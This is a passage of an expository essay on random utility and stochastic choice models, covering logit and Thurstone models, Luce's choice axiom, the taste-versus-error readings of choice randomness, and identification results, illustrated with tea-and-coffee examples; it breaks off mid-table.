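# What random utility and stochastic choice models take a preference to be

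## Choice probabilities and the two ways to read them

Stochastic choice models are mathematical models that predict choice probabilities. A choice probability is the long-run share of occasions on which a person picks a given option from a given set, or of people who pick it. The older economic account of choice starts from a ranking, which is one person's ordering of the options from better to worse. The ranking is complete, so the person can compare any two options, and transitive, so someone who puts tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa also puts tea above cocoa. A person who strictly followed a ranking without ties would always choose the highest option on offer. Stochastic choice models predict probabilities because real people often answer the same question differently on different days, and often disagree with one another on the same day.

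Suppose a tally of drinks shows tea chosen over coffee 75% of the time. The tally could cover one person, Mara, who made tea on 300 of 400 mornings, or 400 people in one building on one morning, 300 of whom made tea. In *Stochastic Choice* (2016), a chapter of their textbook on revealed preference, Chambers and Echenique set up the mathematics to fit either case. They take a finite set of options and, for every non-empty menu $A$ drawn from it, a list of non-negative numbers $P_A(x)$ that add up to one. On one interpretation, $P_A(x)$ is the fraction of a large population who choose $x$ from the menu, where each person has a stable ranking that may differ from other people's. On the other, a single person chooses at random, and $P_A(x)$ is her probability of choosing $x$.

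Their example for the population case is a pair of shops. An observer knows how many people bought Italian wine in one and how many bought French cheese in the other, but not whether the people who bought the French product in one shop bought the Italian one in the other. The observer could find out by following individuals. If the observer in the tea building came back on ten mornings and found 300 people who always made tea and 100 who always made coffee, the 75% would be between-person disagreement, meaning stable differences between people's answers. If nearly everyone made tea on seven or eight mornings out of ten, it would be within-person noise, meaning variation in one person's answers to the same question. Neither finding would explain why Mara makes coffee on the particular mornings she does.

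### Random utility and the logit formula

A random utility model puts a number on each option, its utility, and makes that number a random quantity. Every occasion brings a fresh draw for each option, and the chooser takes the option with the highest draw. (Strzalecki (2025), in *Random Utility*, gives a current textbook treatment.) Most applied versions are additive. They split the utility of tea into two parts,

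$$U_T = v_T + \varepsilon_T,$$

where $v_T$, the systematic utility, is a fixed number and $\varepsilon_T$, the random term, is a random addition to it. Coffee has its own $v_C$ and $\varepsilon_C$. The chooser takes tea when $v_T + \varepsilon_T$ is larger than $v_C + \varepsilon_C$, or, after moving terms across, when $\varepsilon_C - \varepsilon_T$ is smaller than $v_T - v_C$. So the probability of tea is the probability that the gap between the two random terms falls below the gap between the two systematic utilities.

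To get a number out of this, the modeller has to assume a distribution for the random terms. The logit model assumes independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a hump-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The attraction is convenience: the difference between two such draws follows the logistic distribution, which has a simple formula, and the choice probability comes out as

$$P(\text{tea}) = \frac{e^{v_T}}{e^{v_T} + e^{v_C}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_T - v_C)}}.$$

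The probability of tea divided by the probability of coffee is the odds, $e^{v_T - v_C}$, and the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is $v_T - v_C$. For the tea tally the odds are 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1, and the logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so tea's systematic utility is about 1.1 higher than coffee's. A gap of zero would give tea a probability of 50%, a gap of 2.2 gives 90% and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%, but no finite gap gives 100%.

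The 1.1 is only a difference between utilities, so utilities of 1.1 and 0 fit the tally exactly as well as 101.1 and 100. Its size also depends on the assumed spread of the random term, which modellers call the scale. If the spread were twice as wide, the gap would have to be 2.2 to produce the same 75%. Choice data cannot separate the scale from the size of the utility gap.

For a larger menu $A$ the formula keeps its shape, with one exponential for each option in the denominator:

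$$P_A(x) = \frac{e^{v_x}}{\sum_{y \in A} e^{v_y}}.$$

If cocoa is added to the menu with the same systematic utility as coffee, the exponentials of the utilities for tea, coffee and cocoa are 3, 1 and 1, so tea is chosen 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. The odds of choosing tea over coffee are still 3 to 1. This property, that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer, is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce built his model of choice on it. For pairs, statisticians call the same formula the Bradley–Terry model. AI developers fit it to people's comparisons of chatbot responses to train reward models, which score new responses.

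The main alternative to logit is probit, or the Thurstone model, in which the random terms follow the normal distribution. For large menus it has no formula as simple as logit's. For a pair, if the random terms are independent and each has variance one, the probability of choosing tea is $\Phi\big((v_T - v_C)/\sqrt{2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A 75% probability then corresponds to a utility gap of about 0.95, which differs from the logit model's 1.1 mostly because the two models use different units.

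Each set of draws also puts all the options in order, so a random utility model amounts to a probability distribution over rankings. The logit model of the three drinks gives these:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| tea, coffee, cocoa | 30% |
| tea, cocoa, coffee | 30% |
| coffee, tea, cocoa | 15% |
| cocoa, tea, coffee | 15% |
| coffee, cocoa, tea | 5% |
| cocoa, coffee, tea | 5% |

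Tea stands above coffee in the first two rows and in the fourth, and those add up to the original 75%.

### Taste or error

On the taste reading, the other rankings in that table are real preferences. The random term is part of what people prefer, and it varies between occasions or between people, so 15% of people, or Mara on 15% of mornings, prefer coffee to tea and tea to cocoa. On the error reading, there is a single ranking, the one given by the systematic utilities, with tea first and coffee and cocoa tied below it. The random term is a mistake or disturbance that sometimes makes the choice depart from that ranking.

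The randomness can be taste or error whether the data come from one person or from many, so there are four cases.

| | One person, many mornings | Many people, one morning |
|---|---|---|
| **Taste reading** | Mara wants tea on most days and coffee after a bad night. She drinks what she wants every time. | Three quarters of the office like tea better and one quarter like coffee better, today and every other day. |
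| **Error reading** | Mara always likes tea better, but one morning in four, half asleep, she opens the wrong tin. | Everyone in the office likes tea better, but the two urns look alike and a quarter of the staff fill their cups from the wrong one. |

Chambers and Echenique's two interpretations differ only in the column, but He and Natenzon (2023) apply one model in two ways that differ in both row and column. In the first, the probabilities are market shares, and the randomness stands for differing tastes among consumers who are each perfectly rational. They illustrate this with published estimates of the demand for cars. In the second, the randomness stands for imprecision and noise in one individual's decisions. Both pairings are natural, since a car buyer's decision looks considered and a quick repeated answer in a laboratory looks fallible, but the mathematics doesn't require them.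 The randomness could also come from one person's changing moods, or from many people misreading the same label.

Real tallies probably mix differences between people with variation in what one person chooses. Suppose that in an office of 100, 60 people always want tea, 10 always want coffee, and 30 waver and choose each drink half the time. The tally is 75 teas, and the 30 waverers may be following a mood or not paying attention. According to *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review of empirical work on choice models, differences between people are only one component of unobserved variability. The evidence it reviews also suggests that the spread of the random term is unlikely to be constant across people, or for one person across times and places, and that the random term is unlikely to be independent of the systematic part. The basic logit model assumes both constancy and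 independence. If Mara chooses more erratically when she is tired, a single logit gap of 1.1 averages over mornings when she distinguishes sharply between her options and mornings when she barely does.

Whether the kitchen should keep stocking coffee, which makes up 25% of choices, depends on which reading is right. On the taste reading, dropping coffee leaves Mara with the wrong drink one morning in four, or a quarter of the office with the wrong drink every morning. On the error reading, dropping coffee harms nobody and saves people from a mistake.

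The error reading also needs an assumption about the mistakes. In the logit model, the option with the higher systematic utility always gets more than half of the choices in a pair, so the majority choice is the truly preferred one. This follows from assuming that the disturbance favors neither option. If the tea urn stands by the door and hurried people take whatever is nearest, tea could get 75% of the choices in an office where most people would rather have coffee. Someone who calls the minority choice a mistake therefore needs to explain how the mistake comes about, and the choice counts alone don't provide that explanation.

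### Preference as disposition and preference as evaluation

In this literature, "preference" can mean either a disposition to choose or an evaluative ranking. In the first sense, someone who prefers tea is disposed to pick it when the choice comes up. In the second, they judge tea better, all things considered, whatever they then do. Guala, in *Preferences* (2019), takes the dispositional view. For him a preference is like the solubility of salt, a fact about what would happen in given circumstances, which for preferences include the person's beliefs. This leaves the mechanism open. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, hold that preferences are real mental states that motivate choices, and that choices are evidence of them.

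Guala's proviso about beliefs matters because people with opposite preferences can make the same choice. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he mistakenly believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. Anyone who looked only at where they ate would wrongly conclude that Tony prefers Bella Napoli. So even on the dispositional account, some choices misrepresent a person's preference because they rest on a false belief. Mara's choice of the wrong tin is one of these if she thought it held tea.

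The philosopher Johanna Thoma ties preference more closely to behaviour. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the view that to prefer one outcome to another is to choose it, or to be disposed to choose it. Her main reason is that a notion of preference that doesn't specify mental causes covers people who choose from habit, impulse, duty or calculation, as well as the rats and pigeons that economists also model. The view does require choosers to respond consistently to what they believe about their options, and Mara, counted over 400 mornings, does not obviously do so. The economist Paul Samuelson's founding condition for this approach, which Guala quotes, is that someone who selects one bundle over another does not "at the same time" select the other over the first. Choosing tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday can satisfy that condition, but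 only if the preference changes overnight.

For a perfectly consistent chooser the dispute hardly matters in practice. Dietrich and List point out that in simple choices without risk, exactly one ranking then fits the choices, so a ranking in the head and a summary of behaviour give the same ranking. With a 75% share, no single ranking fits every choice. Someone who thinks of preference as a disposition can say that the 75% is itself the preference. Guala allows that dispositions may be probabilistic, as when petrol catches fire only with a high probability. The fourth morning's coffee then expresses that disposition, and unless a false belief was involved, it is hard to say what the mistake would be. If preference is instead an evaluation, a choice can go against the ranking, so the error reading makes sense. The taste reading is also possible, but it becomes the claim that Mara's evaluation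 changed.

Dietrich and List propose settling such ties with more kinds of evidence. They borrow a case from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest offered three apples takes the medium one, but takes the small one when the largest is gone. No ranking of the apples by themselves fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, or may have preferences over apples together with their social setting, and we cannot tell which from the choices alone. We might find out by asking the guest or observing what they do in a new situation. Likewise, Mara could report whether she meant to make coffee, which a count of cups does not record.

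The dispositional account also extends to groups, which bears on the right-hand column of the table of four cases. Guala describes a hiring committee whose three members rank the candidates Smith, Jones, Brown; Brown, Smith, Jones; and Jones, Brown, Smith. In pairwise votes, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two to one. Read as choice probabilities, these votes are three shares of 67% that form a cycle. A logit model cannot reproduce them, because Smith's systematic utility would have to be higher than Jones's, Jones's higher than Brown's and Brown's higher than Smith's. Each member has a consistent ranking and the taste reading is true of all three, but the committee as a whole has no ranking.

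## What Thurstone, Luce, Marschak and McFadden took the randomness to be

Between 1927 and 1977, the people who built these models gave different explanations of why choices vary. Some of them derived the same formula from different assumptions, so the formula alone isn't enough to tell how its inventor explained the variation.

### Thurstone's fluctuating observer

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that no instrument can register, such as the excellence of a sample of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he began from the fact that an observer gives different answers when comparing the same two samples at different times. He concluded that something in the observer fluctuates, and he called it the discriminal process, meaning whatever goes on in a person when she reacts differently to different samples. He declined to say whether it was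 mental, neural, chemical or electrical.

Thurstone defined a sample's scale value, $S$, as the position of its most common discriminal process on a psychological scale. The sample's discriminal dispersion, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of its discriminal processes around $S$. A sample that looks excellent one day and mediocre the next has a large dispersion. In the additive version of a random utility model, $S$ is the systematic utility and each day's departure from $S$ is the random term.

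His law follows from one rule: the observer judges sample 1 better whenever its process on that occasion lies higher on the scale than the process for sample 2. If both processes follow normal distributions, so does the difference between them. Its mean is $S_1 - S_2$ and its variance is $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two departures in the same judgment. The proportion of judgments in favor of sample 1 is the chance that this difference is positive. Thurstone turned the relation round, so as to get from an observed proportion to a distance on the scale:

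$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the observed proportion converted into standard deviations of the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes about 0.67 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Thurstone defined the spacing of the scale so that one observer's processes would be normally distributed, and he thought experiments could show whether the spacing that worked for one sample also worked for the others.

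An observer comparing lifted weights can be wrong, because one cylinder really is heavier, but when observers compare handwriting, nothing outside them settles the answer. Thurstone therefore wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions in his law are not proportions of "correct" judgments but "merely proportions of similar judgments". He was less consistent about the dispersions, which he called "ambiguities (discriminal errors)" in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* and, looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, described as the subjective ambiguity or stability of a stimulus. Despite the word "error", he did not hold the error reading, because his observer has no fixed ranking that she fails to report. Her scale values only summarize her most common reactions, and her less common reactions are just as much hers. That puts him nearer the taste reading, though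 he was describing how good something seems to a judge, who may not be choosing anything for herself.

### From one observer to many

Thurstone set out five cases of the law, each with more assumptions than the last.

| Case | Who judges | Assumption added | Scale distance $S_1 - S_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | one observer, many times | $r$ is the same for every pair | the full formula |
| II | many observers, once each | processes are normal across the group | the full formula |
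| III | as in I or II | $r$ is zero | $x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$ |
| IV | as in I or II | dispersions differ only a little | about $0.707\,x_{12}(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)$ |
| V | as in I or II | all dispersions are equal, and serve as the unit | $1.414\,x_{12}$ |

Thurstone simplified the full law because it has too many unknowns. If every pair had its own correlation, each new proportion would add another unknown, and the equations could never be solved. Even with a single $r$ for all pairs, an experimenter needs at least five samples. Five samples make ten pairs, which give ten observed proportions for nine unknowns: four scale values, four dispersions and $r$. (The fifth sample sets the zero and the unit.) Four samples give only six proportions for seven unknowns. This minimum does not apply to Case V, the version people usually mean by "the Thurstone model", which assumes equal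 dispersions, but Thurstone warned against making that assumption without an experimental test.

Case II merges within-person noise with between-person disagreement. Thurstone took the equation he had used in Case I for one observer comparing the same pair hundreds of times, and applied it to hundreds of people comparing the pair once each. He acknowledged that this required assuming a normal curve for the group, which might be false, whereas for a single observer the curve was normal by definition. He thought the assumption probably held for lifted weights. He was less sure about handwriting, but adopted it there for practical purposes, calling it safe if "the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the samples.

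Suppose 60 of 100 judges love ornate handwriting and always put sample 1 first, while 40 love plain handwriting and always put sample 2 first. The proportion is 60%, $x_{12}$ is 0.25, and Case V gives a distance of 0.36 of a dispersion. If a single observer put sample 1 first 60% of the time, the same distance would mean she could barely tell the samples apart, whereas every judge in this group sees a clear difference.

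Thurstone nevertheless kept using the two kinds of data interchangeably. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* he considered showing a slightly better and a slightly worse sample "to a subject repeatedly or once to a group of subjects", and expected a small majority for the better one either way. In the nationality study he applied Case V to a group of observers who each judged once. Such a group is likely to split, since people of different backgrounds may favor their own.

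### Luce's axiom

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for analyzing paired comparisons. Each item $i$ has a positive rating $\pi_i$ and beats item $j$ with probability $\pi_i / (\pi_i + \pi_j)$. The best-fitting ratings are those for which every item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The method does not model how the judges decide, and it gives ratings even where no ranking exists. In the hiring committee's cycle of two-to-one votes, every candidate wins three votes out of six. Bradley and Terry's method therefore gives all three the same rating and predicts that each candidate will get 50% of the votes in each contest, though the winner of each contest got 67%.

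Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from a condition on choice itself, which he called the choice axiom. Take a menu $A$ and a smaller menu $B$ drawn from it. For any option $x$ in $B$,

$$P_A(x) = P_A(B) \times P_B(x),$$

where $P_A(B)$ is the chance that the choice from $A$ falls somewhere in $B$. In the drinks example, the choice from the menu of tea, coffee and cocoa falls on tea or coffee 80% of the time, and a chooser who has only those two takes tea 75% of the time. The axiom then fixes tea's share of the full menu at 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%.

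The ratio formula follows in a few lines, provided that in every pair each option has some chance of being the one chosen.

First apply the axiom to a pair, with $B = \{x, y\}$. This gives $P_A(x) = P_A(B)P_B(x)$ and $P_A(y) = P_A(B)P_B(y)$. Dividing one by the other cancels $P_A(B)$:

$$\frac{P_A(x)}{P_A(y)} = \frac{P_{\{x,y\}}(x)}{P_{\{x,y\}}(y)}.$$

This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, derived here from the axiom.

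Next, let $z$ be any option and let $w(x)$ be the odds of $x$ against $z$ when only those two are on offer. In the menu $\{x, y, z\}$, the odds against $z$ are still $w(x)$ for $x$ and $w(y)$ for $y$, so the odds of $x$ against $y$ are $w(x)/w(y)$. By the first step, these odds are the same in every menu that contains both $x$ and $y$.

Within any menu, then, each option's probability is its own $w$ times a common constant. The probabilities add up to one, which fixes the constant:

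$$P_A(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y \in A} w(y)}.$$

Relative to coffee, tea has a $w$ of 3 and cocoa a $w$ of 1. Writing each $w$ as $e^{v}$ gives the logit formula.

In Luce's derivation, each option has one fixed number, and the chooser picks at random with probabilities proportional to those numbers. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, separate models that make the utility random from models that make behavior a random function of a fixed utility, and Luce's belongs to the second kind. A random utility model can still produce the same probabilities. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, discusses a proof by Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley that Thurstone's Case V does so if double-exponential (Gumbel) random terms replace the normal ones. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024),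 in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, treat the Luce rule and the logit model as equivalent. The two are equivalent in the probabilities they give, but not in their account of where those probabilities come from.

### What kind of rationality the axiom expresses

Luce offered no mechanism, but in 1977 he called the axiom "a canon of probabilistic rationality" and a natural counterpart, for probabilities, of Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's principle, in the form known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, concerns choice without probabilities. If a menu is shortened and some of the options a person might have chosen remain, then those are exactly the options the person might choose from the shorter menu. Other theorists doubted that the two principles were so closely related, and one had written in 1973 that Luce's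 condition "falls in a different category altogether".

Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) proved the link in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*. They dropped the requirement that every option have a positive probability of being chosen. They then showed that the choice axiom holds exactly when the options with positive probability obey the weak axiom, and so are the top-ranked options in some ranking that allows ties, and the surviving options keep their relative probabilities when the menu shrinks. A chooser who fits the axiom therefore behaves as if she first found the best options on the menu and then broke ties among them at random by Luce's formula.

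An example shows why the first part is needed. Suppose a person takes coffee 25% of the time when the menu is tea and coffee, but never takes it once cocoa is added, although she still sometimes takes tea. This breaks the weak axiom. It also breaks Luce's axiom, because coffee's share of the larger menu would have to be 25% of the combined share of tea and coffee. That combined share is positive, so coffee's share would have to be positive too.

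The theorem implies that tea and coffee tie for Mara in the first stage, because she chooses each with positive probability. Her 75% for tea then comes entirely from the tie-breaking. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that the tie-breaking numbers may reflect things irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as past experiences and mental associations. They also connect their result to random utility. As the spread of the random terms shrinks toward zero, mistakes between better and worse options disappear and only choices between tied options remain random. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) instead take Luce's numbers to represent a stochastic preference, in which one option ranks above another if it is more likely to be chosen when each is added separately to the same menu. On their view Mara prefers tea, while on the two-stage view she is indifferent and usually breaks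 the tie in favor of tea. How often she chooses each drink is consistent with both views.

### Marschak and the changing ordering

Economists started from a theory in which the consumer has a ranking and always follows it. In *Probabilising the consumer*, Lenfant (2018) traces the first probabilistic version of this theory to Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1936. Georgescu-Roegen borrowed the psychologists' idea of a least perceptible difference. He reasoned that a consumer who chooses several times between two close bundles of goods will hesitate, and he wrote $p(x, y)$ for the probability that $x$ seems the greater. Only a consumer with plenty of time would behave as the standard theory required. He therefore treated randomness as a failure to discriminate, an early form of the error reading. Economists almost never mentioned the idea before 1950.

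Critics of consumer theory used the possibility that tastes change against it. In 1953 the psychologist George Katona complained that defenders of utility theory could always attribute a contradiction to "a change of tastes". If a person's ranking may change with each choice, her choices can never refute the claim that she maximizes utility.

In 1960, Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block formalized the changing ranking as the random utility model, without assuming a particular distribution for the utilities. According to Hess and colleagues, Block and Marschak had in mind one person who repeats the same choice on independent occasions. The person has a definite ranking on each occasion, but it may differ the next time. This is the purest form of the taste reading of one person's variation, since every choice follows the ranking the person has at that moment. The model also partly answers Katona,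 because a stable distribution over rankings rules out some data. For example, adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing one already on the menu.

Marschak's aims were theoretical and experimental. He and his colleagues wanted to learn whether people's choices fit such a model, and they did not try to relate the probabilities to the characteristics of the options or the choosers. Lenfant argues that Marschak was also looking for a route to a cardinal utility, meaning one whose differences are meaningful. The economist Gérard Debreu took up that question in a 1958 theorem.

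### McFadden, Manski and the analyst's ignorance

In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden turned the model into a tool for forecasting, and changed what the randomness referred to. Hess and colleagues describe the shift. McFadden had a population in view, whose members have different tastes and each face the choice once. He divided utility into a part that the analyst can observe and a part that the analyst cannot. In a study of commuting, the observable part might be

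$$v = -0.04 \times \text{minutes} - 0.20 \times \text{dollars},$$

with coefficients (invented here) that the analyst estimates from thousands of trips. The ratio of the two coefficients is the price the commuters put on time, 20 cents a minute or $12 an hour. Doubling the scale would double both coefficients and leave their ratio alone, so the analyst can value travel time without knowing the scale. This valuation was among the first practical uses of the model.

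Everything else that affects commuters' choices goes into the random term. Charles Manski's 1977 paper on the structure of random utility models lists its contents as unrecorded attributes of the options, unrecorded differences in taste, errors in measuring the recorded data, and stand-in variables used for the ones that matter. A commuter's choice may differ from what the analyst expects because the bus is crowded, because she hates crowds, because the analyst has the wrong travel time for her street, or because the analyst used the average fare when she pays a student fare. In all four cases she knows what she prefers and chooses it.

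Econometricians call this random term the "error term", which is easy to confuse with the error reading. For McFadden and Manski, the error is the gap between the analyst's prediction and the choice. The chooser needn't have made a mistake, and the first two items on Manski's list are real preferences that the analyst doesn't observe. In the table of four cases, their account belongs under the taste reading of many people, but it doesn't claim that a particular person's taste varies from day to day.

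Hess and colleagues note that an agent's error of perception may be impossible to identify separately from the analyst's error of measurement. Suppose the timetable gives 30 minutes for the bus and a commuter drives, although a 30-minute bus ride would have been the better choice for her. She may wrongly believe the bus takes 40 minutes, or it may really take 40 and the timetable is wrong. She made a mistake only in the first case, but the analyst's data are the same in both.

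McFadden also argued that his population and Marschak's single person are formally equivalent, since the probability that one person would choose an option in imagined repetitions is also the probability that someone drawn at random from a large population would choose it. Thurstone had equated the two in much the same way in 1927, and had identified this as an assumption about the group. The equivalence applies to one choice by one randomly drawn person, and does not hold when the analyst can follow the same people over time.

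### Debreu's recordings

In 1960 Debreu reviewed Luce's book and raised an objection that Gul and colleagues describe as anticipating the best-known violation of Luce's model. A person chooses among three recordings: a Debussy quartet, and Beethoven's eighth symphony under two different conductors, F and K. Offered the Debussy and either Beethoven, he takes the Debussy with probability 3/5. Offered the two Beethovens, he takes each with probability 1/2. The odds in the pairs give the Debussy a $w$ of 3 and each Beethoven a $w$ of 2, so Luce's formula gives the Debussy a probability of

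$$\frac{3}{3 + 2 + 2} = \frac{3}{7}$$

when all three are on offer. As *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) recounts the case, he would rather have Debussy when the choice is between two records, and rather have Beethoven when it is among three. A second conductor has turned a 60% chance of hearing Debussy into 43%.

Intuitively, he seems to choose a composer first, taking Debussy three times in five, and then a conductor. A random utility model can represent this. The table compares the distribution over rankings that Luce's formula implies with one in which he chooses the composer first.

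| Ranking, best first | Luce's formula | Composer first |
|---|---|---|
| Debussy, F, K | 21% | 30% |
| Debussy, K, F | 21% | 30% |
| F, Debussy, K | 17% | 0% |
| K, Debussy, F | 17% | 0% |
| F, K, Debussy | 11% | 20% |
| K, F, Debussy | 11% | 20% |

Both columns reproduce the choices from pairs (up to rounding) and differ only in the choices from the menu of three. In Luce's column, Debussy ranks between the two Beethoven recordings about a third of the time. Someone who cares greatly about conductors might have such rankings, but they are absurd when the two recordings are nearly identical.

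The trouble comes from assuming that the random terms are independent. Thurstone's Case V, fitted to the same pairs, gives the Debussy about 44%, hardly better than Luce's 43%. Thurstone's full law can fix this through the correlation $r$. He had noticed that an observer in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples at once, but he set $r$ to zero to keep the arithmetic manageable. If the listener's liking for the two Beethovens rises and falls together, the chance that one of them beats the Debussy stays near 2/5 when the second is added.

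Transport economists make the same point with buses. Suppose half the commuters in a town drive and half take a red bus, and the company then paints half of its buses blue. Luce's formula treats the blue bus as a third option as good as the other two, so it gives a third of the commuters to each and predicts that one driver in three will stop driving. On Manski's account this is clearly a mistake, because crowding, the walk to the stop and whatever else the analyst left out are the same for both colors. McFadden later developed a wider class, the generalized extreme value models, in which the random terms of similar options can be correlated.

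If the randomness is taste, whether one listener's or a population's, Debreu's case refutes one particular distribution of tastes and leaves the taste reading intact. A town in which half the people prefer driving to any bus is rational, and so is each person in it, which weakens Luce's description of his axiom as a canon of rationality. The theorem of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues shows which half of the axiom fails. The weak axiom holds because every recording has some chance of being picked from every menu that includes it. The other half fails because it requires relative probabilities to stay the same when the menu shrinks. A listener who chooses the composer first takes the Debussy 60% of the time and the F recording 20% of the time from the menu of three, odds of 3 to 1. Without the K recording, the odds are 3 to 2.

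On the error reading, the 3/7 is sometimes correct. Suppose someone puts a second tin of coffee on the shelf where Mara sometimes picks the wrong tin. If she was reaching blindly, she now has another wrong tin to pick, and her share of tea should fall, perhaps to the 60% that Luce's formula gives. If she mistakenly believed that the tea had run out, she will make that mistake as often as before, and her share of tea will stay the same. A defender of the error reading therefore has to know which mistake she makes to predict her choices from a new menu.

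## What choice frequencies alone can show: the mathematical results

Suppose the analyst knew exactly how often people choose each drink from every menu of two or more drinks drawn from tea, coffee and cocoa. There are four such menus (three pairs and the full set), and $n$ options make $2^n - n - 1$. Yellott calls this a complete choice experiment and defines two theories as indistinguishable if no possible result would let anyone reject one and keep the other. Many possible results fit both the taste and error readings, but some would rule out one or the other.

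### Why Gumbel random terms give the logit formula

Holman and Marley's proof that Gumbel random terms produce the logit formula turns the choice into a race. Each drink has a value $w = e^v$, which is 3 for tea and 1 each for coffee and cocoa. Each drink also has an alarm clock that rings after a random wait. The waits follow the exponential distribution, so a clock that has not yet rung has the same chance of ringing in the next second, however long it has been silent. If the clock's rate is $w$, the chance that it is still silent at time $t$ is $e^{-wt}$.

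A Gumbel random term is minus the logarithm of a wait $Y$ with rate 1. A drink's utility is therefore

$$v + \varepsilon = \ln w - \ln Y = \ln\frac{w}{Y}.$$

The drink with the largest $w/Y$ is also the drink with the smallest $Y/w$, and dividing a rate-1 wait by $w$ gives a wait with rate $w$. So the drink with the highest utility is the one whose clock rings first. Tea's clock rings at about time $t$ with density $3e^{-3t}$, and each of the other two is still silent then with probability $e^{-t}$. Multiplying these and adding up over all times gives

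$$\int_0^\infty 3e^{-3t}\,e^{-t}\,e^{-t}\,dt = \frac{3}{5},$$

which is the 60% from the logit formula. For any menu the same integral gives $w_x$ divided by the sum of the $w$'s.

This proves that Gumbel terms are enough to get logit. Yellott's 1977 paper determined whether other distributions also give logit when the random terms are independent and have the same distribution for every option. Some do if the data come only from pairs, because a choice from a pair depends only on the difference between two random terms, and distributions other than the Gumbel also have differences that follow the logistic curve. Yellott's example, taken from the statistician R. G. Laha, has a page-long formula, and he remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. Once the data include choices from three options as well as from pairs, only the Gumbel distribution works.

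Thurstone's normal distribution is easier to identify. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent random quantities is normal, each of them must be normal too, so choices from pairs are enough to identify the normal model. Thurstone had assumed this nine years earlier. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* (Rockwell and Yellott, 1979) showed that for any number of options, there are two different distributions that predict the same choice frequencies in experiments of that size but different frequencies when one more option is added. Yellott had suspected that three options would be enough to distinguish any two distributions.

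Yellott concludes that without independence, we cannot recover the distribution of the random terms from choices. If Mara is eager for any hot drink on some mornings, the same random amount is added to the utilities of tea, coffee and cocoa. This amount cancels in every comparison, so her choices are the same whatever its distribution.

He also found a condition that leads to the Gumbel distribution without assuming Luce's axiom. Suppose someone chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. It seems reasonable that her chance of choosing coffee should stay the same if she is instead offered ten identical servings of each drink, or any other equal number, and again takes one. Among models with independent random terms of the same distribution, only the Gumbel model guarantees this. Debreu's recordings are a different case because only the Beethoven is duplicated.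 The drinks condition is equally reasonable whether her choices vary because her tastes change or because she makes mistakes.

### Why the scale cannot be recovered

Double both systematic utilities and both random terms, and whichever drink had the higher total for Mara still has it, so she makes the same choice on every single morning. If $s$ is the scale of the Gumbel terms, the logit formula becomes

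$$P(\text{tea}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_T - v_C)/s}},$$

and the tally determines only the ratio $(v_T - v_C)/s$.

Suppose Mara takes tea rather than coffee on 75% of mornings and her colleague Omar does on 90%. The ratio of the utility gap between tea and coffee to the spread of the random term is then 1.1 for Mara and 2.2 for Omar. If their random terms have the same spread, the utility gap is twice as large for Omar. If the gap is the same for both, Mara's random term has twice the spread, which would mean that her moods vary more on the taste reading, or that she is more careless on the error reading. Observing more mornings would make the 75% and 90% more precise but would not show whether the gap or the spread differs.

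Adding a third drink helps a little. If Omar's log-odds are twice Mara's for every pair of drinks, a difference in scale alone could explain how their choices differ. If his are twice hers for tea against coffee but equal to hers for coffee against cocoa, scale alone cannot explain the difference, and the two must differ in the relative sizes of their utility gaps.

The zero point has a similar problem when the menus do not overlap. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm work out what the logit model can recover from any collection of menus. If a survey offers tea against coffee, and separately offers soup, salad and a sandwich, the logit model gives each group its own zero, and more data from these menus cannot show whether people would rather have tea or soup. Adding a menu with both would give the groups a common zero. Some collections of menus cannot test the model at all. If the survey compares tea, coffee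 and cocoa only with milk, one pair at a time, some set of utilities fits whatever people choose, as long as no comparison is unanimous.

### When a mix of rankings can explain the frequencies

Logit is one distribution over rankings. In its broadest form, the taste reading only requires that some distribution over rankings produce the frequencies. Block and Marschak found conditions that the frequencies must then satisfy. For every option and every menu that contains it, an alternating sum must not be negative. The sum starts with the option's share of the menu, subtracts its share of every menu that adds one option to that menu, adds its share of every menu that adds two, and keeps alternating up to the full set.

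This is because the result is the total weight of the rankings that place everything missing from the menu above the option and everything else on the menu below it. Here is the calculation for tea, with logit shares of 75% against either rival alone and 60% against both.

| Menu | Calculation for tea | Rankings that it counts |
|---|---|---|
| tea, coffee, cocoa | 60% | tea first |
| tea, coffee | 75 − 60 = 15% | cocoa, tea, coffee |
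| tea, cocoa | 75 − 60 = 15% | coffee, tea, cocoa |
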